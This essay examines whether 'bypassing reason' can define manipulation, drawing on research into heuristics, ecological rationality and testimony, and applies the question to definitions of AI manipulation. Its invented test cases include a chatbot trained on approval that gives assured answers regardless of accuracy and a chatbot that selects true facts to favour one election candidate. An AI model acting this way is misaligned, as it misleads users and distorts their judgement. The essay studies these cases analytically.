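# The objection that ordinary human reasoning is itself heuristic, and what it means for defining AI manipulation

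## The test of bypassing reason and the objection to it

Manipulation is a way of influencing people that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, and that most people find objectionable. A robber coerces a shopkeeper by threatening him, a friend persuades rationally by laying out the case for a cheaper mortgage, and a relative manipulates the family by sulking until it cancels its holiday. Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation but not on what makes them manipulative. One common proposal, the bypassing test, is that an influence is manipulative when it works without engaging the target's rational capacities. The proposal has spread from philosophy into work on artificial intelligence, where researchers, companies and regulators want to distinguish chatbots that manipulate their users from those that inform them.

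The objection to the test is that people seldom work through the arguments for what they believe. They rely on signs such as a familiar brand name, a doctor's word or the queue outside a restaurant, and much of the time they are right to. If reasoning well often means relying on such signs, then an influence that works through a sign instead of an argument need not be manipulative, and the test does not settle where manipulation begins.

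### The test and its appeal

How much the test covers depends on what counts as a rational capacity. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, the philosopher Moti Gorin (2014) lists four that few would dispute: the capacities to assess and revise beliefs by the basic rules of logic, to weigh options against one's own beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust those attitudes in response to new information, and to act on one's judgement about what one has most reason to do. On the plainest understanding, an influence bypasses these capacities when it does not engage them at all. The purest examples are science-fiction thought experiments. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who determines another man's choices by controlling his brain with a device, and Alfred Mele imagined a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder.

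Gorin thinks that philosophy's dominant view of manipulation, if it has one, is that manipulators necessarily bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. Gorin considers this view false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) gives two reasons people might hold it. First, manipulation contrasts with rational persuasion, so it seems natural to suppose that it must work without engaging reason. Second, the description fits some cases perfectly. Suppose that a message urging people to drink a cola, flashed too briefly for anyone to notice, made them buy it. Almost everyone would call that manipulation, and the reason that comes to mind is that the viewers had no chance to think about the message.

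According to the entry, popular accounts of subliminal advertising almost certainly exaggerate its power. It still works as a thought experiment, but this means the example that best fits the test is largely imaginary and differs in kind from the cases people argue about.

Gorin also describes a moral argument for the view that manipulation bypasses reason. Its premises are that rational persuasion is benign, even exemplary, and that manipulation is wrong. It concludes that rational persuasion cannot be manipulative, and that manipulation must be wrong because it leaves reason out. The weak step is the assumption that engaging someone's reason is always benign.

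### How AI research and policy use the test

Recent definitions of AI manipulation rely heavily on the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Its examples include exploiting heuristics and biases and misrepresenting information. In rational persuasion, by contrast, people change their minds only if the evidence withstands their scrutiny.

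*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines manipulation as influencing people "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Anthropic uses the document in training, so the wording has some practical effect. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describe subliminal techniques as bypassing a person's "rational defences", though the Act's ban has further conditions, including significant harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models, says that manipulation often "bypass[es] deliberative scrutiny" and gives the example of emotional framing that works through cues rather than the merits of an argument.

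These definitions differ over what gets bypassed. Someone can be aware of a claim without scrutinising it, and can exercise rational agency with little scrutiny, for instance by asking a competent person for advice and following it. The word "illegitimate" in Anthropic's definition also matters, because if some means of bypassing rational agency are legitimate, then bypassing is at most part of what makes an influence manipulative, and some other criterion must separate the legitimate means from the rest. Anthropic partly draws this distinction through examples, accepting evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

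Other definitions focus on what the target knows. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence exerted to achieve a goal without the target's "full awareness or understanding". It also reports that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

### Shortcuts, cues and other people's word

Stating the objection exactly requires a few terms from psychology and philosophy. A heuristic is a rule for judging or choosing that uses only part of the available information. For example, someone might pick the one insurer on a list whose name they recognise, ignoring the prices and the small print. A cue is an observable feature that a person uses to infer something unobserved. The familiar name is a cue to the insurer's soundness, a confident tone to the speaker's knowledge, and dark clouds to rain.

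Fast thinking, which psychologists also call Type 1 or System 1 processing, is quick, low-effort and mostly unconscious. Slow thinking, or deliberation, is effortful and conscious, as when someone compares two mortgages line by line. People often confuse heuristics with fast thinking, but either can occur without the other. An investor who adopts a simple rule after a week of study, then consciously applies it while ignoring nearly all the available data, is using a heuristic without thinking fast. A chess master who sees at a glance that a position is lost is thinking fast, but may be taking in a great deal of information rather than relying on a heuristic.

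Testimony is a source of belief in which one person tells another that something is true. Most of what people know about history, medicine or their own date of birth comes from it. Deference is adopting a source's view because the source holds it, without judging the matter oneself. A patient who takes two tablets a day because the pharmacist said to is deferring to testimony. A pharmacology student who hears the same instruction and looks up the dose has received the testimony without deferring to it.

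### The objection in premises

With these terms the objection takes the form of a short argument.

1. Much good reasoning goes from cues, or from what other people say, to a belief or a choice without any examination of the arguments.
2. Such reasoning is often rational.
3. So an influence that works by supplying a cue or a piece of testimony can succeed without engaging deliberation and still leave the person reasoning well.
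4. An influence that leaves a person reasoning well is not manipulative merely because it did not pass through deliberation.
5. So the failure to engage deliberation does not mark an influence as manipulative.
6. If a defender of the test answers that reasoning from cues and testimony also engages reason, then people who fake cues and tell lies engage reason as well.
7. So "bypassing reason" leaves open which influences are manipulative.

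Premise 1 is a psychological claim that hardly anyone will deny. The objection depends mostly on premise 2. A critic could grant that shortcuts are useful and still insist that they are a substitute for reasoning, as a calculator is a substitute for doing sums. The objection therefore needs an account of why going by a cue, or taking someone's word, can be rational in its own right. One such account comes from the study of heuristics that work well in their environments, and another from the philosophy of testimony.

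Premise 4 rules out only the inference from "no deliberation took place" to "this was manipulation". Under this premise, an influence that leaves someone reasoning well could still be manipulative for another reason, such as the influencer's motives.

The pharmacist example illustrates premise 6. Suppose a fraud in a white coat gives the patient the same instruction in the same voice. The patient notices the coat, assumes the fraud is trained and takes two tablets, as before. The patient reasons the same way in both cases, so under the test either both the pharmacist and the fraud engage the patient's reason or both bypass it. The test therefore fails to distinguish the honest pharmacist from the fraud, who deceives the patient.

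*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act on a user's behalf, gives an example with the same structure. One AI agent prompts its user to stand up because the user's vital signs suggest a health risk. Another gives the same prompt mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules on how customers should behave. The paper treats the first as possible support for the user's interests and the second as possible exploitative manipulation, though the user may react to both without thinking. The distinction depends on whose interests the prompt serves and what the user understands about it, not on whether the user thinks fast or slowly.

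The argument can support a strong conclusion or a weak one. The strong conclusion is that the test is empty, so that "it bypassed her reason" means little more than "it influenced her in a way I object to". The weak conclusion is that the test needs a further criterion to pick out the objectionable influences from all those that work without deliberation. The premises support the weak conclusion better, because the test does have some content. Frankfurt's device engages no rational capacity even on the most generous description, and the test classifies it correctly and for an intelligible reason. But the weak conclusion is enough to show that a definition of AI manipulation would be seriously incomplete if it needed a further criterion for nearly every real conversation with a chatbot.

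### The dilemma of strict and loose readings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contains a related difficulty about how literally to take the word "bypass". This difficulty does not depend on any theory of heuristics.

On a strict reading, the test covers only influences that produce behaviour without any rational deliberation, as hypnosis and subliminal messages supposedly do. Ordinary manipulation rarely works this way. The target of a guilt trip thinks about the other person's feelings, and a teenager under peer pressure to smoke weighs smoking against being scorned by friends. Both are standard examples of manipulation, and both involve deliberation. Some philosophers apply the test instead to influences the target doesn't notice, but guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious.

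Gorin gives an example of a manipulator who needs the target's reason to work properly. A presidential candidate who doubts that God exists quotes Scripture at rallies to win over religious conservatives. The voters infer that the candidate shares their outlook, and given their values, a shared outlook is a reason to vote for someone. The plan would fail if they could not draw this inference.

Read loosely, the test counts as manipulation any influence that brings something non-rational into a person's deliberation. This includes guilt trips and peer pressure, but also many influences that nobody minds. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking move people who already know the facts. Appeals to the Golden Rule invite a listener to imagine how it feels to be on the receiving end. People dress up for a job interview to make an impression, although one smart outfit is poor evidence of what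 they are usually like. It would be odd to call all of this manipulation, at least if the word implies criticism. One could use the word neutrally and call these examples harmless manipulation, but one would still have to explain what makes other instances harmful, which was the original question.

A natural way to repair the test is to widen "reason" so that appeals to emotion can count as rational, since fear of a real danger is a sensible response to it. The smoking pictures then no longer count as manipulation, but we still have to decide which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to what the test was supposed to settle. Premise 6 of the objection widens "reason" in the same way, but for cues and testimony instead of emotions.

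The interview example is not clear-cut, because an applicant who arrives in a suit has shown some knowledge of the conventions and some willingness to make an effort. An interviewer who gives the suit a little weight may therefore be reading weak evidence correctly. Whether dressing up counts as non-rational influence then depends on how well smart clothes correlate with the qualities employers want, and the loose reading provides no way to determine that.

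The view that Gorin attacks also says that manipulators may subvert rational capacities instead of bypassing them, and a defender of the test has a better chance with this half of the view. If subverting means putting someone into a state that stops the capacities from working, such as panic or compulsion, it covers politicians who frighten the public before introducing a security bill. It does not cover a doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment and truthfully tells her that 10 per cent of patients die, knowing that she would have accepted if told that 90 per cent survive. The doctor creates no panic and uses a bias that the patient already had.

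If subverting means keeping the capacities from serving the person's own ends, the doctor's choice of words counts. But Gorin also gives the example of James, who stands to inherit from his cousin Jacques. James knows that Jacques believes life without God would not be worth living, and gives him the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself. On Gorin's view, James has manipulated Jacques using only good arguments. A defender of the test could reply that James is wicked but not manipulative, and the example rests on an intuition that not everyone will share. If the intuition is right, though, manipulation can work entirely through deliberation, and the test's errors are not limited to cases involving shortcuts.

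### Four test cases

Four cases, all invented, bring out where the test gives trouble.

- The pension default: An employer enrols new workers in a pension plan at the contribution rate that its advisers think best, and leaves them free to change it. Most workers never think about the rate and stay where the employer put them.
- The copied seal: A seller of food supplements prints on each bottle a badge that looks very like a medical association's seal of approval. Shoppers who have learned that the real seal goes with tested products buy the bottle without reading further.
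- The confident chatbot: A company trains a chatbot on its users' approval, and the answers come out long and assured whether or not they are accurate. Users who take length and assurance as signs of knowledge believe the right answers and the wrong ones alike.
- The one-sided chatbot: A chatbot answers questions about an election with nothing but true facts, all of them chosen to favour one candidate. A user checks several of the facts, finds them correct and reasons carefully from them to a vote.

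The pension default is a nudge, a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing options or changing incentives much. On the strict reading of the test, it is the only one of the four cases that looks like manipulation, because workers who never consider the rate have not deliberated about it. The other three involve reasoning, since the shopper draws an inference from the seal, the confident chatbot's users draw one from its manner, and the one-sided chatbot's user deliberates at length. Yet people would probably complain about the pension default least. On the loose reading, the copied seal and the confident chatbot plausibly count as well, but the one-sided chatbot still does not, because it contributes only facts.

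The two chatbots are also hard to classify under existing definitions. The definition that Akbulut and colleagues use requires the influence to be deliberate, but the confident chatbot could mislead users without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. As for the one-sided chatbot, Anthropic prohibits creating false impressions through selective emphasis, but classes this as deception, which it lists separately from manipulation.

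The copied seal is the simplest of the four cases and perhaps the most difficult for the test. A shopper who buys a bottle with the genuine seal and one who buys a bottle with the imitation both see the seal, remember that sealed products have been tested, and pay. Any difference in how well this reasoning serves them depends on a fact outside their minds, namely whether a medical association ever examined what is in the bottle.

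## Ecological rationality and shortcuts that work

Some psychologists think that the quality of a piece of reasoning, such as the shopper's inference from the seal, depends partly on facts outside the reasoner's mind. On their view, called ecological rationality, a way of deciding is rational to the extent that it reliably serves a person's ends in the environment where they use it. If they are right, going by a cue can be a good way to reason and not just a poor substitute for one, which is what premise 2 of the objection requires.

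### Simon and bounded rationality

The view goes back to Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who in the 1940s began to criticize economists' standard picture of the decision maker at the time. In that picture, a rational person considers all the options, assigns a probability and a value to every outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Simon thought nobody could do this for most real decisions. Even in chess, where every position has a best move, no one can calculate it in a reasonable time. He proposed studying bounded rationality instead, meaning how people with limited time, knowledge and computing power manage to decide well enough.

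One shortcut is satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that qualifies, without checking whether a later one is better.

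Simon wrote that "bounded rationality is not irrationality", in a passage that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2015) uses as an epigraph in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the person's ability to compute as the other. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, complain that most later research on human inference looked only at people's limited abilities and neglected the structure of the task.

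In the 1990s, Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues began studying the neglected half of Simon's account, the environment. In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer recalls that some researchers were using Simon's term "bounded rationality" to mean optimisation that includes the time and effort of searching, and others to mean irrationality, so he introduced the term "ecological rationality". In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (2000), Todd and Gigerenzer call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment.

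Thorstad lists three reasons why rational people often use heuristics: heuristics save effort, people lack the ability to carry out many of the alternatives, and in some settings simple rules are more accurate than complex ones. The first two reasons alone would make heuristics an excusable second best. The third is bolder because it implies that even a person with unlimited time might do better to ignore some of what she knows.

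### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

Extra information can hurt a person's judgment because she seldom knows beforehand which of it she should disregard. *The recognition heuristic* (2011), an article that Goldstein co-wrote, argues that more information is better for fitting a formula to data one already has, but not necessarily for predicting what one does not yet know.

Suppose a café owner wants to use records from ten past days to predict how many lunches she will sell next Friday. She could take the average of the ten days, or she could fit a formula that accounts separately for the day of the week, the weather and the school holidays. To compare the two methods, imagine that she makes the forecast many times, each time using records from a different set of ten days.

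- The bias of a method is the gap between the average of all these forecasts and the number of lunches she would sell on an average Friday of that kind. (This has nothing to do with the "cognitive biases" that psychologists study.)
- The variance of a method measures how much the forecasts differ from one another. It is their average squared distance from their own average.
- The expected squared error of a forecast is the bias squared, plus the variance, plus the noise, which is the variation from day to day that no method could predict.

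Suppose the plain average is 3 lunches too low because Fridays are busy, so its squared bias is 9. It doesn't depend much on which days the owner recorded, so let its variance be 4. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both methods, its expected squared error is 13. The formula has no bias, but she has to estimate the effect of rain or of a school holiday from two or three days each, and one odd day can throw the estimate off. If the formula's variance is 20, its expected squared error is also 20, and the plain average is more accurate.

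With a hundred days of records, the formula becomes more accurate than the plain average. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, so the expected error is 9.4 for the plain average and 2 for the formula.

A formula overfits when it follows the accidents of the data used to build it. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use the trade-off between bias and variance to explain why heuristics can be accurate. Ignoring information may add some bias, but it reduces variance and with it the risk of overfitting. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay, in *Blame the Norm. On the Challenge of Ecological Rationality*, criticise much of what the ecological school says about rationality, but they accept the statistics. Simple rules do better with small samples from a complex and noisy environment, while complicated methods do better with larger samples and less noise.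 Many everyday decisions rely on small, noisy samples; few people, for example, have bought enough used cars to estimate how much weight to give each feature of a car.

### Take-the-best

The best-known heuristic of the school is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. Its inventors usually illustrate it with the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule requires a ranking of cues by their validity. Cue validity is how often a cue points to the right answer, among the cases where it points to any answer:

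v = R / (R + W)

Here R is the number of right inferences and W the number of wrong ones, counted over all the pairs in which the cue favours one side. Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated cue validities for the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people. Having a team in the top football league had a validity of 0.87, because in 87 per cent of the pairs where only one city had such a team, that city was the larger. Being the national capital had a validity of 1, but this cue is rarely useful because it applies only to the 82 pairs that include Berlin, out of 3,403.

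Someone who follows take-the-best proceeds like this:

1. If she recognises only one of the cities, she chooses it. If she recognises neither, she guesses.
2. If she recognises both, she considers the most valid cue.
3. If she knows that one city has the feature, and does not know the same of the other, she chooses the city that has it and stops.
4. Otherwise she moves on to the next most valid cue, and guesses if she runs out of cues.

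A person is deciding whether Munich or Heidelberg is larger. She recognises both, knows that neither is the capital, and doesn't know whether either has hosted a great exposition. She knows that Munich has a top football team and Heidelberg has none, so she answers Munich without considering railway lines or universities. Her answer would be the same even if every remaining cue favoured Heidelberg.

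Todd and Gigerenzer report a test of take-the-best on 20 data sets, including the German cities, which researchers had selected for variety in the number of objects and cues. The researchers compared it with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for giving each cue its best weight; Dawes's rule, which counts the cues for and against an option and treats them equally; and a "minimalist" rule, which is like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order. Each method learned from one part of the data and was then tested on another.

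| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data it had learned from, but it fell nine points on new data, while take-the-best fell four and ended up ahead. In an earlier test on the German cities alone, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that take-the-best averaged 65.8 per cent correct and regression 65.7 per cent, even though they had let the regression use the true populations to set its weights.

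It is enough for the objection that a rule ignored two thirds of the available cues without losing accuracy, even if its three-point lead would not persuade a statistician to give up regression. Dawes's rule suggests where the benefit comes from. It uses every cue, and it also did slightly better than regression on new data. So regression seems to have suffered mainly from trying to estimate exact weights, and part of the credit that people give to using fewer cues should go to avoiding that estimation.

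The environment also has to suit the rule. Suppose three cues have correct weights of 4, 2 and 1. The top cue outweighs the other two together, so a person who stops there always gives the same answer as one who adds up all three. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, she will sometimes go wrong, because a city with only the top cue should lose to a city with both of the others. *Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) describes this condition and two related ones, any of which guarantees that a rule like take-the-best has no more bias than a linear formula. It cites Özgür Şimşek's study of 51 real-world data sets, which found such conditions to be very common. In the median data set, a rule of this type did as well as linear regression in about 90 per cent of cases.

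Similar rules can work where the stakes are higher. The statistician Leo Breiman and colleagues designed one that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm. It was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. Speed also matters in an emergency room, since waiting for more measurements delays treatment.

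### The recognition heuristic

Step 1 of take-the-best can also be used on its own. Someone who recognises only one of two objects infers that it has the higher value. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe asking about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly said San Diego. All of the Germans had heard of San Diego, but about half had never heard of San Antonio. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates the idea.

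Recognition works as a cue for city size because newspapers write more about large cities. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each large German city, and asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. The number of articles correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with recognition. Recognition correlated 0.60 with population, so the residents had picked up some information about the size of German cities without studying it.

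How well the heuristic performs is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a test consists of all the possible pairs from a set of N cities, and that the person taking it recognises n of them. The recognition validity, a, is the share of right answers she gets by choosing the recognised city when she recognises only one. The knowledge validity, b, is the share she gets right when she recognises both and has to use whatever else she knows. There are N(N−1)/2 pairs, of three kinds:

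- n(N−n) pairs contain one recognised city, and she gets a share a of these right;
- (N−n)(N−n−1)/2 pairs contain none, and she gets half of these right by guessing;
- n(n−1)/2 pairs contain two, and she gets a share b of these right.

Adding up the right answers, dividing by the number of pairs and doubling both top and bottom gives:

expected accuracy = [2n(N−n)a + (N−n)(N−n−1)/2 + n(n−1)b] / [N(N−1)]

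Goldstein and Gigerenzer apply this to three imaginary sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The youngest has heard of none of the cities, so she guesses throughout and scores 50 per cent. The eldest has heard of all 100, so she can never use recognition and scores 60 per cent. The middle sister has heard of 50. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 contain one city she recognises, and she gets 2,000 of these right. In another 1,225 pairs she recognises neither city, and she gets about 612 right by guessing. She recognises both cities in the remaining 1,225 and gets 735 right. Her total is about 3,347, or nearly 68 per cent, which is higher than her eldest sister's score even though she recognises half as many cities. With these values of a and b, the score peaks at just over 68 per cent for someone who recognises 60 cities, and declines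 as the number rises further.

Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a less-is-more effect. If a and b stay constant as n grows, it occurs whenever a is greater than b, meaning that recognition alone is a better guide than what else people know about the things they recognise. If b were also 0.8, the eldest sister would score 80 per cent and come first.

The less-is-more effect has been small in real people, where it has appeared at all. When Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the largest cities in Germany and the United States, the students scored 71.4 per cent on the German cities and 71.1 per cent on the American ones. They also tested 16 Munich residents on American cities over four weeks. As the unfamiliar names became familiar, accuracy on the repeated questions fell from 74.8 to 71.3 per cent. In a study of English FA Cup football, Turkish students who knew little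 about the teams forecast 63 per cent of the results correctly, and British students 66 per cent. The Turkish students did almost as well despite knowing less, but they did not do better. Later studies have had mixed results, and researchers have argued about when the effect occurs and how to detect it.

It is probably uncommon, because a and b seldom stay constant as someone learns more names, and because people also know some facts for certain. Goldstein and Gigerenzer calculated that a student who knew only the five largest American cities in order, and guessed the rest, would have scored 71 per cent on the American test.

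The objection requires only that people can often ignore information and still judge about as well as they would have with it. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that ignorance is an advantage.

### The dispute with the heuristics-and-biases programme

The opposing school is better known. In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began to document errors that people make repeatedly because they rely on heuristics. In their most famous problem, people read a description of a woman named Linda that suggests she is a feminist. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This cannot be right, since everyone who is both is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that heuristics can be useful. They granted, for example, that how easily instances come to mind is a fair clue to how common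 something is. But other things also affect what comes to mind, so the heuristic produces predictable mistakes.

Tversky and Kahneman measured rationality by comparing people's judgements with the rules of logic and probability, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues measure it by how often a judgement is right and how much effort it takes. The two schools also disagree about how good the evidence of error is. Gigerenzer points to a 1967 review of 110 articles, which concluded that the laws of statistics gave a good first approximation to how people draw inferences. The pessimistic findings came later, and Ortmann and Spiliopoulos cite research that attributes the change to a new experimental method, in which people read descriptions instead of learning from experience. Gigerenzer adds that when he and two colleagues tried to replicate a famous study of how people judge the frequency of letters,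 they found no systematic bias. He also argues that the wording of an option can carry information that listeners are right to use, which is relevant to whether nudges give people reasons.

Gigerenzer calls himself a contestant in this dispute, and Spiliopoulos works at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin, where much of the ecological research took place, so their accounts may be somewhat partisan. These replies also don't justify every error. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents, and no fact about the environment makes 10 cents a reasonable answer.

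On Thorstad's account of the bat-and-ball problem, people replace "$1.00 more than the ball" with "$1.00" and quickly subtract. The same quick subtraction would have been correct if the bat had cost $1.00. The mistake is answering an easier question than the one asked, which a slow reader can also do, so even here speed is not quite the cause.

In Thorstad's hotel example, the woman who satisfices may turn down an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and end up in a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. Her method was sensible even though the choice was poor. Simon's followers usually say that a choice is rational if a rational method produced it. Thorstad prefers to assess the method and the choice separately. This seems right, because otherwise we would have to claim either that the room was a good choice or that she should have inspected every hotel in town. It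 also means that a bad outcome does not prove that someone reasoned badly.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has raised a broader worry, that fast thinking often serves people badly in modern life. Shortcuts work well when there are plenty of useful cues, but someone comparing pension funds or loan terms faces abstract, numerical questions on which a familiar name or a vivid example is a poor guide. Businesses may also have arranged the cues to suit themselves. Proponents of ecological rationality can accept this, because they never claimed that a heuristic works everywhere. But it limits how far their findings support the objection, since evidence about German cities is little evidence of how well people choose loans.

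### Is success explained only after the fact?

"Rational in its environment" can sound like praise given to a shortcut after it has worked. If the shortcut fails, one can always say that the environment was the wrong one. Simon admitted something similar about bounded rationality. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that one could "fit a lot of things into it by foresight and hindsight".

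The school has a good answer as far as the theory goes. Its members test heuristics on new data, as in the contest on 20 data sets, and state in advance which environments suit which rule. Todd and Gigerenzer predict, for instance, that take-the-best will do well where the importance of cues falls off steeply, or where there are few cues and many objects. Goldstein and Gigerenzer also made predictions that could easily have failed. Using only lists of which German cities their students recognised, they predicted whether average accuracy would rise or fall each time they changed the number of cities on the test, and they were right in 26 of 28 cases.

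The answer is less helpful to the person who has to decide. Researchers can work out a cue's validity by counting right and wrong inferences against the census figures, but a shopper knows it only roughly, from experience.

Boudry and colleagues question whether a person deserves credit for a successful shortcut. They imagine an engineer who builds robots to survive on a distant planet and gives them simple rules that suit the conditions there. The robots do well by following the rules blindly, but it was the engineer who did the reasoning, using ordinary statistics and logic. Boudry and colleagues think natural selection shaped our heuristics much as the engineer designed the robots' rules. If so, a shortcut might serve us well without our having reasoned well, and premise 2 would be in doubt.

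Some animals follow a cue even when other information counts against it. Norway rats prefer food they have smelled on another rat's breath, even if that rat was sick. People can seem almost as inflexible. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students that German cities with top football teams tend to be larger, then asked them to compare cities they recognised but knew had no team with cities they had never heard of. The students chose the recognised city 92 per cent of the time, although what they had just learned favoured the other one.

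What the students had learned only slightly favoured an unknown city over a recognised city without a team. The unknown city had a 5 in 22 chance of having a team, and cities with a team were larger than cities without one in 78 per cent of pairs. If we assume even odds when neither city had a team, the unknown city had about a 56 per cent chance of being the larger. In earlier surveys of Chicago students, however, recognised German cities had been larger than unrecognised ones about 80 per cent of the time. Sticking with recognition was therefore defensible, even if no student did this calculation.

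People also differ from the robots in that they can learn which cues to trust, and can often say why they trust them. Someone who has noticed over the years that she hears more about big cities than small ones has a reason for her inference, even if she never states it. The argument of Boudry and colleagues has more force against shortcuts that people inherit and never check. Their other main claim is that we still need logic and probability theory to explain why heuristics succeed. This does not weaken the objection, because the case for ignoring information in a small, noisy sample already rests on ordinary statistics.

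The research supports the claim that deciding quickly and ignoring information are not in themselves failures of reason. Suppose a user believes the chatbot because it sounds confident. To fault her reasoning, a critic would have to show that the chatbot's confident answers are often wrong or that she had grounds to suspect it, not just that she decided quickly or never looked at the evidence.

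## Testimony and rational trust in what other people say

The objection's other argument for premise 2 comes from testimony. Someone who takes a friend's word for something usually hears only a conclusion, so she has no argument to weigh. Yet it seems reasonable to believe a friend who says the last train leaves at midnight.

In 1690 John Locke wrote that other people's opinions, even when they happen to be true, make us "not one jot the more knowing". Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, see this as a reaction against the medieval habit of arguing from authority. But in the following century David Hume called relying on testimony a "species of reasoning", and thought no other kind was more common or more useful. According to Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, most philosophers now accept that testimony is an important source of knowledge, and argue mainly about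 how and when people can learn from it.

If taking someone's word is a kind of reasoning, as Hume thought, then a speaker does not bypass a listener's reason just by leaving out the evidence. But taking someone's word may be good reasoning only under certain conditions, and philosophers disagree about what those conditions are.

### When a hearer may believe a speaker

Reductionists, who follow Hume, say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a piece of testimony reliable, and that these reasons must ultimately rest on perception, memory and inference, not on more testimony. Anti-reductionists say that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has reason to doubt him. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid held that God gave people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. The best-known modern version is Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle. *Sincerity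 and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) says that under this principle a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents to her as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

Reductionists might hope to show from experience that people mostly tell the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* summarises two difficulties that the philosopher Tony Coady raised for this. First, to check Alice's word I may need Bill's, and to check Bill's I may need Carly's, so I either go round in a circle or never finish. Second, nobody has time to confirm for herself a fair sample of what she has heard about history, medicine and biology.

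Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, agrees that this project looks hopeless but thinks hearers can manage without it. In *Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994), she argues that a hearer needs grounds only for thinking that this speaker, on this occasion, is sincere and competent on the topic. She calls the default right to believe "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

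Fricker's requirement is less strict than it sounds. Hearers have to keep monitoring the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness, which they mostly do unconsciously, but they don't have to vet him. If no such signs appear, they may presume that he is sincere. They may also presume that he is competent on everyday matters, such as his own name or what he had for breakfast. On subjects where people often make mistakes, hearers need to know something about his abilities.

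Suppose a traveller in a new country asks a stranger for directions, and he says her hotel is three blocks down the road. Burge's principle allows her to believe him unless something seems amiss. Fricker's account allows it if she has stayed alert and noticed nothing wrong, assuming that the way to a nearby hotel counts as an everyday matter. Critics of Fricker's kind of reductionism think the traveller knows too little about the stranger to satisfy it. Its defenders reply that she can draw on the context, for example by reasoning that he has nothing to gain by sending her the wrong way. But even a reductionist who sided with the critics would object that she lacked evidence about the stranger. Nobody in this debate thinks she should have asked him how he knew where the hotel was and then assessed his answer.

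The views differ more when the hearer knows nothing about the kind of speaker she is dealing with. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report and no reason to trust it either. Believing it seems irrational, which counts against the default right. Some anti-reductionists therefore add that hearers must be on the lookout for reasons to doubt. Fricker replies that a duty to keep looking for such reasons is hardly different from a duty to assess the speaker, and she seems to be right. Once anti-reductionists accept the duty, the two sides give much the same advice about ordinary conversation. (Whether a chatbot can give testimony at all is a separate question.)

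### Hardwig on relying on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can rationally hold beliefs she could not check even if she tried. He says that he believes relativity physics is correct, although he struggled with first-year calculus and cannot read the books and articles that support it. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, because she can know that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry even if she cannot follow it herself. If such beliefs were irrational, Hardwig points out, people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture came to know more, since each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

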